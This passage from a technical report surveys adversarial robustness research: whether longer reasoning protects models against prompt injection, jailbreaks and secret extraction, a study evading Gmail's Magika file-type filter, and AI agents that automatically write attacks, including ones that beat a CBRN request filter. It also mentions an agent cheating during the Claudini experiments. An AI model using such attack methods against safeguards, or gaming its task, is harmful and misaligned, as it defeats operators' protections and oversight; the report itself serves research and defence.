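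The evidence from the rewriting attack is harder to interpret because the plots show the defender's computation over a series of attempts that ends at the first success. If that figure is the sum across attempts, a series in which the attack never succeeds uses more computation simply because it is longer, and the plots exaggerate the benefit of thinking.

At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of answers with the most thinking than on answers with a typical amount. Zaremba and colleagues found that the model sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker might provoke on purpose. An attacker can also try to make the model think less. One prompt did this to o1-mini and made attacks on it more successful, but the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. Defenders can watch for unusually short thinking.

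### The hypothesis that robust models gain more

Attack-Bard is a set of 200 images altered by up to 16/255 per pixel to fool Google's Bard. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that these images fooled OpenAI's model 46% of the time with little thinking and 39% with the most. To explain this, the paper proposes the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra computation helps more when the model's training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. A model cannot reason its way to the right answer if the attack has already corrupted what it perceives.

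One example shows the mechanism. Several image models described an attacked photograph of a water bird, an American coot, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to choose a label from each description alone. A model without adversarial training described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" whether it thought a little or a lot. The most robust model described a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude chose the wrong bird with little thinking and the coot with more.

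McDonald and colleagues tested the hypothesis on three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures. The original had no adversarial training. FARE has an image encoder fine-tuned on attacks of up to 2/255, and Delta2 went through adversarial training at 8/255 in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers used a white-box PGD attack to try to make each model misname the shape, colour or texture of an object. As a defence, they added a sentence to the prompt that described the object correctly, along with an instruction to trust the text over the image. Repeating the sentence added computation. The table gives the average number of PGD steps before the attack succeeded.

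| Model | Budget | No sentence | Once | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| FARE | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |

The attack on Delta2 needed 2.5 times as many steps with the repeated sentence, compared with 1.2 times for LLaVA. FARE gained more at the smaller budget, which is closer to the one used in its training. No attack on Delta2 succeeded within 100 steps at that budget. These results fit the hypothesis.

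The defence is artificial because the prompt contains the right answer, and an operator who knew the answer would not need to ask the model. It also involves repeating a sentence, which is not reasoning. A budget of 64/255 is a quarter of the brightness range, which is enough to change what the picture shows. The successful attacks on Delta2 turned a ball into something like a cube, so the answer "cube" was no longer plainly wrong.

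A second experiment used real reasoning on the Attack-Bard images. The models chose from 30 labels, either immediately or after a chain of thought of up to 500 tokens.

| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

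Under attack, LLaVA gained 13 images out of 200, while the robust models FARE and Delta2 gained 19 and 22. McDonald and colleagues conclude that only the robust models benefited, since only their gains were significant at the 1% level. But the three gains are not very different, and LLaVA's would have been significant at the more usual 5% level.

Reasoning also did not close the gap between clean and attacked images for any of the three models. The gap stayed at 5.5 points for FARE and near zero for Delta2, and grew from 31.5 to 37.5 points for LLaVA. With reasoning, the robust models got better at recognising images in general. The transfer attack hardly affected Delta2 even without reasoning. Such attacks had also done little to the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network when the substitute had ordinary training.

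Even large models remained vulnerable without robust training. When the models chose from a list of 1,000 labels, reasoning raised accuracy on attacked images from 27.0% to 27.5% for a 90-billion-parameter Llama model and from 13.0% to 18.0% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The experiment closest to OpenAI's used InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length. Thinking for thousands of tokens gave it little robustness until McDonald and colleagues fine-tuned its image encoder on attacked images, after which the gains were substantial. Versions fine-tuned at a budget of 4/255 gained less from thinking than versions fine-tuned at larger budgets, although they started with higher accuracy on attacked images. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already produced most of the possible gain. Some initial robustness therefore seems necessary, but more of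 it does not always increase the benefit of thinking.

### When the attacker can read the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested twelve open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the reasoning length from 100 to 16,000 tokens by cutting the reasoning off at the limit or adding "Wait" to make the model continue.

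Their results largely agree with OpenAI's when judged by final answers. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored instructions planted in a document more often when it reasoned longer, rising from about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning to 75% with the longest. Its success at protecting a secret contained in its prompt also rose, from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

The picture reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the chain of thought instead. By this measure, the robustness of another model, R1-Qwen-14B, against planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. They explain this with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing something forbidden, the chance that a chain of L tokens reveals it is at least

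1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With an invented p of 1 in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

The reversal matters less for planted instructions, as Wu and colleagues concede, because the attacker usually wants to change the final output. It matters more for secrets and dangerous information, since an attacker who can read them in the reasoning doesn't need them in the final output. Companies often hide the reasoning, but participants in a public competition got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal theirs at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

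Hiding the reasoning doesn't protect a model that can act while it thinks. When Wu and colleagues let models write tool calls inside their reasoning, the robustness of Phi-4-reasoning fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The calls were only simulated, so this is weak evidence about real agents.

McDonald and colleagues reply that their method gets large gains from little extra computation, and that a longer prompt avoids the problem because it doesn't lengthen the reasoning. The reply applies only to the repeated sentence. Their InternVL result depended on long reasoning, which an attacker might be able to read.

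### Tests on newer models

Later tests differ on whether longer thinking helps, and much of the difference comes from the choice of attack. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests harmful requests whose purpose becomes clear only when the model combines pieces of a long text. *RedPhys* (2026) covers planted instructions and altered images. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to plant instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The table gives the share of attacks that worked, except in the first row, which gives the share of unsafe answers.

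| Test | Least thinking | Medium | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful purpose spread over a long text | 73.0% | 35.4% | 19.6% |
| *RedPhys*, planted instructions, Qwen3.5-9B | 54.6% | 66.8% | 66.5% |
| *RedPhys*, one of the image attacks, Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1% | 54.0% | 53.4% |
| Yin and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Terra, ten attempts | 48.4% | 45.0% | 43.6% |

The first row shows a large improvement because the model has to work out what the request is for before it can refuse, and thinking lets it do that. In the other rows, the whole attack is already in the model's input. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) describes an attack aimed at the reasoning itself. Of the minimal, low and high effort settings on GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded most often at low effort, 76% of the time. At high effort it succeeded 68% of the time, a difference of only four requests out of 50. *Strong but Brittle* (2025)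 likewise reports that two attacks aimed at reasoning succeeded more than 85% of the time against OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort.

Reasoning has also given models little protection against people who adapt their attacks as they go. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition with 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, in which reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and longer reasoning barely changed the robustness of o3-mini.

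Reasoning models can still be more robust than ordinary ones. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine reasoning models by pressuring them to change their answers over several turns. Most resisted better than ordinary chat models, though misleading suggestions worked on all nine. The benefit may depend on writing the reasoning out. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models that compress their reasoning into a few vectors to save computation were generally less robust than models that write it out.

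### A flat curve can reflect a weak attacker

Yin and colleagues show that an attack whose success stays near zero over many attempts may be unsuited to the model. Two earlier methods for training an attacker scored 0% against GPT-5.6-Terra on 560 test cases, with ten attempts at each. Both methods learn from successful attacks, and the untrained attacker had none to learn from.

Yin and colleagues therefore trained their attacker, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on easier targets first. After training against GPT-5-nano, it still failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra. After further training against GPT-5.6-Luna, a model of intermediate robustness, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts against Terra. Those successes were enough for it to learn from Terra directly, after which it broke 45.0% of the test cases within ten attempts. Terra had not changed, so the earlier success rates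 of zero reflected the limits of the attackers.

Attacks on reasoning models also need to suit the way the target reasons. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) reports that instructions written in the target's reasoning style succeeded up to 50% of the time, while similar standard instructions never did. In OpenAI's 2025 results, longer thinking reduced the success rates of the attack with many examples and the planted web instructions to about zero, but neither attack was adaptive, which is a reason for caution about those results.

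An attacker can also think for longer. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker at OpenAI that succeeds more often when it uses more computation during an attack. OpenAI used it for adversarial training of GPT-5.6, so the company no longer relies on longer thinking alone. This fits McDonald and colleagues' view that adversarial training and longer thinking work best together, but Wallace and colleagues still call robustness "far from solved".

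### Who pays for the thinking

Longer thinking requires the defender to use more compute on every query, including the harmless ones. In the *RedPhys* test, the average output grew from 76 tokens to 2,080, about 27 times as many, but none of the attacks became less successful. If one query in 10,000 is an attack, adding 2,000 tokens to each answer means generating 20 million extra tokens per attack. Adversarial training uses most of its extra compute once, during training.

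An attacker who has to query the model also pays for longer answers, but only on their own attempts. As with a larger model, the attacker is at a relative disadvantage only if an attack takes more attempts, as it did for OpenAI's human testers, who needed twice as many.

Some of the defender's spending on longer thinking also improves ordinary answers, so it isn't purely a security expense. Zaremba and colleagues also suggest saving the longest thinking for situations where a mistake would do serious harm. An agent could think longer before it sends money or deletes files. This works for actions that a program can recognise by type, but it is less useful for harmful requests in conversation, which attackers usually disguise as harmless.

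## A production malware filter: an evasion test on a system in use

Companies usually run a model as one part of a larger system, so a wrong answer does harm only if the rest of the system lets it through. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested this on Gmail's attachment scanning. They attacked Magika, a neural network that identifies file types, and got a malicious PDF delivered. The researchers came from Google and Google DeepMind, and several had built Magika. They had Gmail's permission and sent the file only to their own account.

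### Why a malware scanner needs the file type

*Magika* (2024) explains that a string of bytes contains no reliable marker of its format. The traditional tool for identifying formats, the Unix command "file", is more than fifty years old and matches the bytes against known patterns. Small changes confuse it. In one example, it recognised short pieces of JavaScript only after someone removed the spaces around the equals sign.

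Magika learns from examples instead. It reads 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end, and gives a probability for each file type it supports (113 at the time of the study). Google uses it in Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous websites. Google reports that Magika identifies file types 12% better than the earlier rules did, and that 11% more files now reach a specialised scanner for malicious documents.

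Gmail checks an attachment in three stages:

1. A fast scanner looks for the signatures of known malware.
2. One or more routers, including Magika, identify the file type and choose a specialised scanner.
3. That scanner examines the file in depth.

This saves a lot of computation, because running every advanced scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive. But the third stage works only if the second stage picks the right scanner. A scanner built for Windows programs is poorly suited to finding malicious content in a PDF, so an attacker who gets a PDF sent to that scanner doesn't have to evade the PDF scanner.

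Other deployed systems are like Gmail in this. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, and found that weaknesses often came from the way ordinary program code combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, later models had to process data they were never meant to handle. Making each model more accurate did not fix this.

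### A threat model without a pixel budget

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker starts with a working malicious file and alters it to get it past the filter. They separate the two steps because writing malware and crafting adversarial examples take different skills. The altered file must still open in its original format and cause the same harm.

As with a chat model, nothing naturally limits how much the attacker may change, because a malicious file stays malicious as long as it still runs. A tester can check whether it runs by opening it on an isolated machine, but has no comparable test for whether a chat model's answer is harmful.

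The attacker had unusually good access because Google had published Magika with its weights, and Gmail used the same weights at the time. Anyone could therefore compute gradients for part of Gmail's defences on their own computer. Magika's developers had said that they did not design it to withstand attacks, and they had invited people to send them adversarial examples. Gmail adopted it anyway because it was more accurate than the alternatives on many important file types.

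### Success by number of bytes changed

The attack adapts the gradient search over tokens that testers use on language models, but it changes bytes inside the file instead of adding a suffix. Nasr and colleagues first tried it on 1,130 files, ten of each type, without requiring that the files still work afterward. They fooled Magika on more than half of the files by changing fewer than three bytes, and on 90% by changing five.

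Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, so changing five bytes alters about 0.3% of its input, which Nasr and colleagues consider ordinary for an adversarial example. The attack sounds more remarkable than it is when the five bytes are described as one millionth of a five-megabyte file. An attacker can ignore the rest of the file, because the classifier never reads it.

The second experiment required the files to keep their format. Most formats contain stretches that programs ignore, such as comments, and the attack could change only those. Across seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, it eventually succeeded on every file, and changing 13 bytes was enough for 90% success. Keeping the files valid raised the number of bytes the attack had to change, and Office documents needed the most changes. However, Nasr and colleagues confirmed only for the files in their Gmail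 demonstration that the malicious function survived.

The number of bytes changed is a weak measure of the effort an attack takes, as Nasr and colleagues say. Changing 100 bytes in a comment is no more conspicuous than changing 10, and the program makes the changes either way. The count is useful for comparing defences and for showing how close a file is to being misclassified, but it leaves out the expertise needed to find bytes that are harmless to change in each format, and the computation needed for the search. They report only that testing more candidates at each step helped up to about 8,192, with little gain beyond that. They did not test whether a larger classifier would require more changes.

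### The demonstration on Gmail

To test the whole pipeline, Nasr and colleagues chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus products did not recognise, so the signature scanner had no signature for it. They altered it to fool both Magika and traditional file-type tools, and Gmail delivered it.

Besides Magika, the attack had to get past Gmail's rules on file extensions. Gmail blocks some extensions outright and seems to send any file named as a PDF straight to the PDF scanner, however Magika classifies it. The test file therefore had to be sent without its extension. It still opened normally on one version of Linux, but on other systems the recipient might have to add the extension back, and some people would be suspicious of a file without one.

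The paper's summary reports the 90% success rate and the delivery through Gmail in one sentence, which is easy to misread. The attack fooled Magika 90% of the time. For Gmail as a whole, the evidence is a proof of concept with one PDF, and the paper gives no details of a comparison with the unaltered file. This is enough to show that a route through the filter existed, but not to estimate how often an attacker would get through.

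### When the deployed model differs from the released one

An obvious remedy is to keep the public model but run a different one in Gmail. The attacker then has to craft the file on a substitute and hope it transfers. Nasr and colleagues tried several ways to make the private model different, each time assuming that the attacker knew the method but not the random choices or secrets behind it. The attacker could also collect similar training data and train substitutes.

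**Retraining the same architecture** helped the defender at first. With one substitute, changing ten bytes fooled the private model 35% of the time. But the attacker can train more substitutes and look for changes that fool all of them at once. Even one extra substitute raised the success rate markedly, and with many, the attack succeeded almost as often as a direct attack on the private model.

When the filter's architecture differed from that of a single substitute, the attacker had to change more bytes for the same success. To counter this, Nasr and colleagues trained a group of substitutes that varied in the number and width of their layers, all with at least 95% accuracy on ordinary files. Attacks on the whole group transferred better, but could not guarantee evasion if the defender had much more computation than the attacker.

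When the private model read its 1,536 bytes from slightly different, secret positions in the file, attacks crafted on a single substitute transferred far less often. An attacker who trained up to 4,096 substitutes with randomly chosen positions got the success rate back above 90%. The attacker saved some of that computation by sending test files to the target and using its classifications to narrow down the secret positions.

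Adversarial training worked against attacks that changed no more bytes than the attacks used in training, but as attacks changed more bytes than that, they soon succeeded nearly every time. The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered files, from 99% to 97% when it covered changes of ten bytes and to below 90% when it covered fifteen. Gmail handles so many files that even a two-point loss would affect many people, so Nasr and colleagues did not pursue adversarial training further.

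In all but the last of these cases, the attacker's main effort shifts from searching to training substitute models. The attacker may need hundreds or thousands of them, while the defender trains only one private model. But once the substitutes are trained, the attacker can use them on any number of files.

### Scrambling the input with a secret key

The defence that Google adopted borrows from the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. Before the private model reads a file, a program scrambles the selected bytes in blocks of 16 with a secret key. The model learns to classify the scrambled bytes. An attacker can train substitute models with other keys, but those keys turn the same file into different patterns, so a change that fools the substitutes is unlikely to fool the private model.

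AES normally scrambles a block in several rounds, after which a change to a single bit would alter the whole block. That would make the classifier far too sensitive. Google uses one round because more rounds sharply reduced accuracy. The extra step takes less than a microsecond per file.

Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacker 512 substitutes with different keys. The table sets the result beside the earlier ones.

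| Model under attack | What the attacker used | Bytes changed | Success against the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, files need not work | The same weights | 5 | 90% |
| Released model, files keep their format | The same weights | 13 | 90% |
| Retrained model, same architecture | One substitute | 10 | 35% |
| Model with scrambled input | 512 substitutes | 50 | 20% |

The attacker now changes about four times as many bytes as in the second row and succeeds less than a quarter as often. Some of the remaining 20% may not come from the attack, because the defended model also makes mistakes when someone changes many bytes at random.

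This defence fits Kerckhoffs' principle fairly well, since the method is public and its security depends on keeping the key and the model's weights secret. But the key is harder to replace than an ordinary password, because the model was trained on bytes scrambled with that key and would have to be retrained for a new one.

The defence does not remove the adversarial examples. An attacker who obtained the private weights and the key could still succeed, and so could one who sent Gmail enough test files, though the study does not measure how many that would take. Nasr and colleagues claim only that having the public model no longer gives the attacker an advantage. The evidence for this claim is decent but not conclusive, because they tested their own defence and used 512 substitutes against it, whereas the attack that beat the secret positions used up to 4,096.

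### The objection that real attackers don't compute gradients

Critics have long argued that criminals have easier ways past a filter. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a group from academia and the security industry, make this argument most fully in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). They searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two reports and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

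Apruzzese and colleagues then looked at a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated the most targeted sites, and it passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that could plausibly be adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods that don't require computing a gradient. They had restyled the company's name (25 pages), blurred its logo (23), cropped something (20) or left the name out (16). Spammers have used such methods against text recognition for decades.

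This evidence has a gap because the sample contained only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A good gradient attack can continue until the model is confident in the wrong answer, and a page like that would have passed as harmless without reaching an analyst. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that nobody can tell from a finished page how its maker designed it. When they presented the work in 2023, they said they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

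Their account of Facebook's spam defences also supports the objection. The classifier that examines a post's content is the last of four layers. The first three look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and behaviour that differs from normal users'. The first layer would probably stop an attacker who sends thousands of test posts, as many published black-box attacks require. Blocked attackers usually can't tell which layer stopped them.

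*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that attacks on image services, too, were less effective against real cloud services than in earlier tests, where researchers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. It attributed the difference to common mistakes in those tests. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed documented "real-world" cases and noted that academics had staged some of them without malice, so it was unclear who would carry out such an attack maliciously.

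More recent work has not turned up many real gradient attacks. Nasr and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that very few cases were known. In 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy repeated the objection for systems that detect network intrusions. They consider blind changes to the traffic more practical there because these require neither access to the model nor queries to it. But they rely on Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real cases, so their paper adds little new evidence.

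### Queries, working days and what attackers pay

Apruzzese and colleagues also object to the way researchers count attack cost. In a 2021 competition, teams had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded on every page with every detector:

| Place | Queries | Known about the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people, last submission on day 42 |
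| 2nd | 343 | – |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, last submission on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The winners' attack used the fewest queries but may have taken the most working time, with up to 84 person-days against 12 for third place. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the winners deliberately waited to see how others did. Still, a criminal who pays for staff and can query freely would prefer the approach of the team that came last of the four.

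Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos as saying that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool, not computing an adversarial example. The tool has to produce many different attacks that share no feature a defender could use to recognise them. Of the 88 research papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 27% did not mention economics, and only three gave a cost in money.

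### How far the objection reaches

The objection is strong against using a robustness score to predict what criminals will do, but weaker against the tests themselves. One reason Carlini and colleagues gave for testing was to measure worst-case reliability, and that reason holds whether or not criminals use the method. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this. They consider it appropriate for researchers to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, and they note that adversarial examples have uses outside security.

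The reliability argument is weak for Magika, however. Accidental damage would rarely hit the right five bytes out of 1,536, and the model was 99% accurate on ordinary files. That leaves the security argument, which depends on whether the gradient attack was the easiest way to get past the filter.

Nasr and colleagues think fooling the file-type classifier was easier than disguising malware well enough to fool a specialised scanner, which is laborious. This is plausible, but they did not measure how long that disguise takes. They also mention that an attacker could choose the changes to a file by trial and error instead of using gradients, but they do not report how much more computation this would need. Gradients were attractive because Google had published the weights of a model it was using. Most of the systems that Apruzzese and colleagues describe are closed, and Gmail's file-type classifier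 is now partly closed too.

A fixed pixel benchmark could not have revealed any of this, because it has no scanner behind the classifier, no file that must still run and no difference between a public and a private model. The test on Gmail found a weakness with a definite consequence, and Google changed the system because of it. But the result is much narrower than a benchmark's, since it covers one router in one pipeline at one time.

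Apruzzese and colleagues propose that a defender should weigh the likelihood and damage of an attack against the burden of preventing it. By that standard, the change to Gmail is easy to justify even if no criminal had ever tried the attack, because malware in an inbox can do serious damage and the scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. Adversarial training would have been much harder to justify, because it would have made the filter less accurate for every user.

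## AutoAdvExBench: AI agents that write the attacks

A good adaptive evaluation has mainly required expert time, because each new defence needs its own attack. Someone has to get the defence's code running, work out how the defence affects the gradients, build an attack around that and find out why the first version fails. Once the attack works, the search takes seconds per image. On image defences, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out, algorithms that need little compute, such as PGD, do far better than any person could, although people still find the strongest attacks on chat models.

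*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI agents break published image defences, a job that researchers did by hand in the earlier audits. An agent is a language model that can read and write files, run code and choose its next step from the results. If an agent could design the attacks, a research group could have its defence attacked before publishing it, and the work would mostly require computation instead of experts' time.

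### Finding defences that still run

Carlini and colleagues started from 612,495 papers posted to a preprint archive over ten years. A simple text classifier cut these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o cut those to 1,652 that might propose a defence. The researchers then checked these by hand and kept 211 with public code and distinct ideas. They left out most variants of adversarial training because an attack on one would probably work on the others.

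The code from most of the 211 papers no longer ran. After a few hours of work on each, the researchers got the code working for only 46 papers, or 22%. The obstacles were usually outdated software libraries and missing instructions. The benchmark contains 51 implementations because some papers had several defences or several implementations.

AutoAdvExBench also includes 24 exercises from a Google self-study course that presents published defences in code that is as simple as possible. Comparing these exercises with the rest of the benchmark gives an idea of how much of the difficulty comes from the code.

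### The task and the score

The agent receives the defence's source code, a correct way to run it, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget. The budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 of the brightness range for MNIST. The agent must return 1,000 altered images and may use any method and any amount of computation. It can also have the paper that describes the defence, but in early experiments this didn't help and sometimes made the attack worse.

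The tester scores an attack by running the defence on the adversarial images and counting the correct answers, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Carlini and colleagues prefer to report the robust accuracy of every defence. When they need a single number, they count a defence as broken if its robust accuracy is less than half its clean accuracy.

This threshold makes a score of 100% practically impossible. The leading network on RobustBench keeps about 79% of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so even a competent attack on it would count as a failure. AutoAdvExBench contains several adversarially trained networks of this kind. The best agent lowered the accuracy of one, trained with the TRADES loss, from 85.4% to 57.2%, which still counts as a failure.

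### Where the agents got stuck

Simply asking a model for an attack didn't work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1 broke no defences this way, even with eight attempts at each. When they could run their code and correct it up to 30 times, they broke between one and three each. Carlini and colleagues therefore split the job into the steps a human expert would take:

1. Rewrite the defence as one function that takes an image and returns class probabilities.
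2. Make the function differentiable, which means replacing any operation that has no useful gradient.
3. Take a single gradient-sign step to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. Extend this to PGD.

The table shows how many of the 51 research defences each agent got through each stage.

| Stage completed | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
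| Defence rewritten as one function | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Function made differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| Single gradient step works | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| PGD attack works | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 defences. Twenty of these failures came at the first stage, before it had a gradient to follow. Nine each came at the second and third stages, and two at the last. Human experts have also spent longer rebuilding defences than evaluating them.

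The most common problem at the first stage was image processing written in ordinary Python, which is hard to convert into operations a neural-network library can handle. Some defences gave random outputs, and the agent discarded a correct version because its results didn't match exactly. Gradient masking caused most of the later problems. In one case, an operation had no gradient, so the agent made one up that added up the pixel values and gave the attack no useful direction. When masked gradients sent a PGD attack in the wrong direction, the agent never worked out how to fix it.

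### Exercises and research code

The final conference version, in which Carlini and colleagues added newer agents, shows the same gap between exercises and research code at a higher level:

| Attacker | Exercises broken (of 24) | Research defences broken (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

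(The earlier version gives both six and nine as the number of research defences that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke. The 13% corresponds to six.)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did nearly as well as Opus 4 on the exercises but less than half as well on research code. A test built only from exercises would not have shown most of the difference between the two models. The exercises and the research defences are not matched pairs, though, so some of the gap may be because the research defences are harder to break.

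Old software accounts for part of it. Sixteen of the research defences use TensorFlow 1, the first version of a library for building neural networks, and none of the agents in the earlier version of the study broke any of them. The agents kept calling functions that don't exist in TensorFlow 1. Without these sixteen, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rises from 11 of 51 to 11 of 35, or 31%.

All of these scores are from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how well current agents perform. The project's public results table, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody seems to have published scores on this benchmark for 2026 models. The evidence on newer agents comes from attacks on language models.

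### Agents that improve the search itself

*Claudini* (2026) gave agents the harder task of writing a better general search program. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, started with 33 published attack programs and their results. In each of about 100 rounds, it wrote a new program, tested it under a fixed limit on computation, and read the result. The researchers then tested the programs on inputs the agent had never seen.

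| Target | Test | Best earlier program | Best agent-written program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a filter for harmful requests | 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 47.5% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore planted instructions | 50 harmless tasks with a planted instruction | 82% | 100% |

The second result is more impressive. The agent had developed its program by trying to force random text from three unrelated models with about 7 billion parameters. The program still beat earlier ones whose settings the researchers had tuned automatically. The 80% is slightly inflated, because *Claudini* reports whichever version from each run did best on the test requests. A second, independent run reached 75%, so the improvement did not depend on one lucky run.

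The agents invented little and mostly combined parts of earlier programs and adjusted the settings. They depended heavily on the human work they started from. With the full library, Opus 4.6 reduced the loss on its practice task to 0.12, but with only one basic program and internet access, it reached 2.12. *Claudini* suggests that the setup may be partly responsible, because the agent had to run a whole attack to test any idea. Even so, in 100 experiments the agent reached about a tenth of the loss that a standard tuning program reached with 100 trials on each of 25 methods.

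Other studies have used agents to test defences against planted instructions. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that coding assistants read the code of three such defences and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. In *AutoDojo* (2026), five defences kept the success rate of a fixed set of attacks close to zero on one agent, but automated attacks got through all of them except Progent. More generally, *AutoDojo* finds that some defences built into the system around the model do protect against attacks that adapt.

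### Whether attacks are becoming more expensive

Computation per attacked input has risen a lot. The table compares figures from this report's earlier cases with the limits that *Claudini* set. The times assume that the data-centre processor from the earlier estimates runs at top speed, which real programs don't reach.

| Attack | FLOPs per input | Time at top speed |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the leading CIFAR-10 network | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 2 seconds |
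| Short gradient search on a 7-billion-parameter chat model | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 1 second |
| *Claudini*, 20-billion-parameter filter | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 12 minutes |
| *Claudini*, 70-billion-parameter model | 10¹⁸ | 40 minutes |

The last two rows are limits the testers chose, so they don't show the minimum computation needed. They also aren't evidence that the larger model was harder to attack. *Claudini* allowed ten times as much computation against the 70-billion-parameter model as against an 8-billion-parameter version. Because the larger model is about nine times as large, the two limits allow roughly the same number of search steps. The best agent-written program succeeded 92% of the time on the smaller model and 100% on the larger one.

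The human work needed for each evaluation is falling. Running an agent on one AutoAdvExBench defence cost between $0.51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with o1, and testing all 75 took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. If research defences cost the average amount to attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $4 for each one it broke (51 × $0.51 / 6) and o1 about $64, both less than an expert would charge for a day's work.

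Designing an attack can take less computation than using it. For the filter, the agent in *Claudini* practised on a single request with a limit of 10¹⁵ FLOPs per round. A hundred rounds come to at most 10¹⁷ FLOPs, a third of what the finished program could use on one test request. This excludes the computation for running the agent itself, and *Claudini* does not report what that cost.

Crafting attacks therefore takes more computation per input than it used to, but the total cost of an evaluation is probably not rising, at least where people used to do most of the work. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, the 40 minutes in the table cost $2, while an hour of an expert's time costs many times that.

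Agents still save less human time than you would expect from their prices. The agents in AutoAdvExBench received defences that people had already got running, after giving up on 165 others. In *Claudini*, people switched the practice model when progress stalled and stepped in when an agent cheated. When an agent fails to break a defence, a person also has to find out whether the defence is strong or the agent was weak. If an expert needs 20 hours per defence and agents break 37% of them, the expert's time for 100 defences falls from 2,000 hours to 1,260, because 63 defences still need a person.

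Few studies record how much human time an attack still takes when an AI agent helps develop it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives one figure from the neighbouring field of cryptography. One of its researchers worked with Claude for a week to develop an attack on HAWK, a candidate digital signature scheme, and the model did most of the work autonomously.

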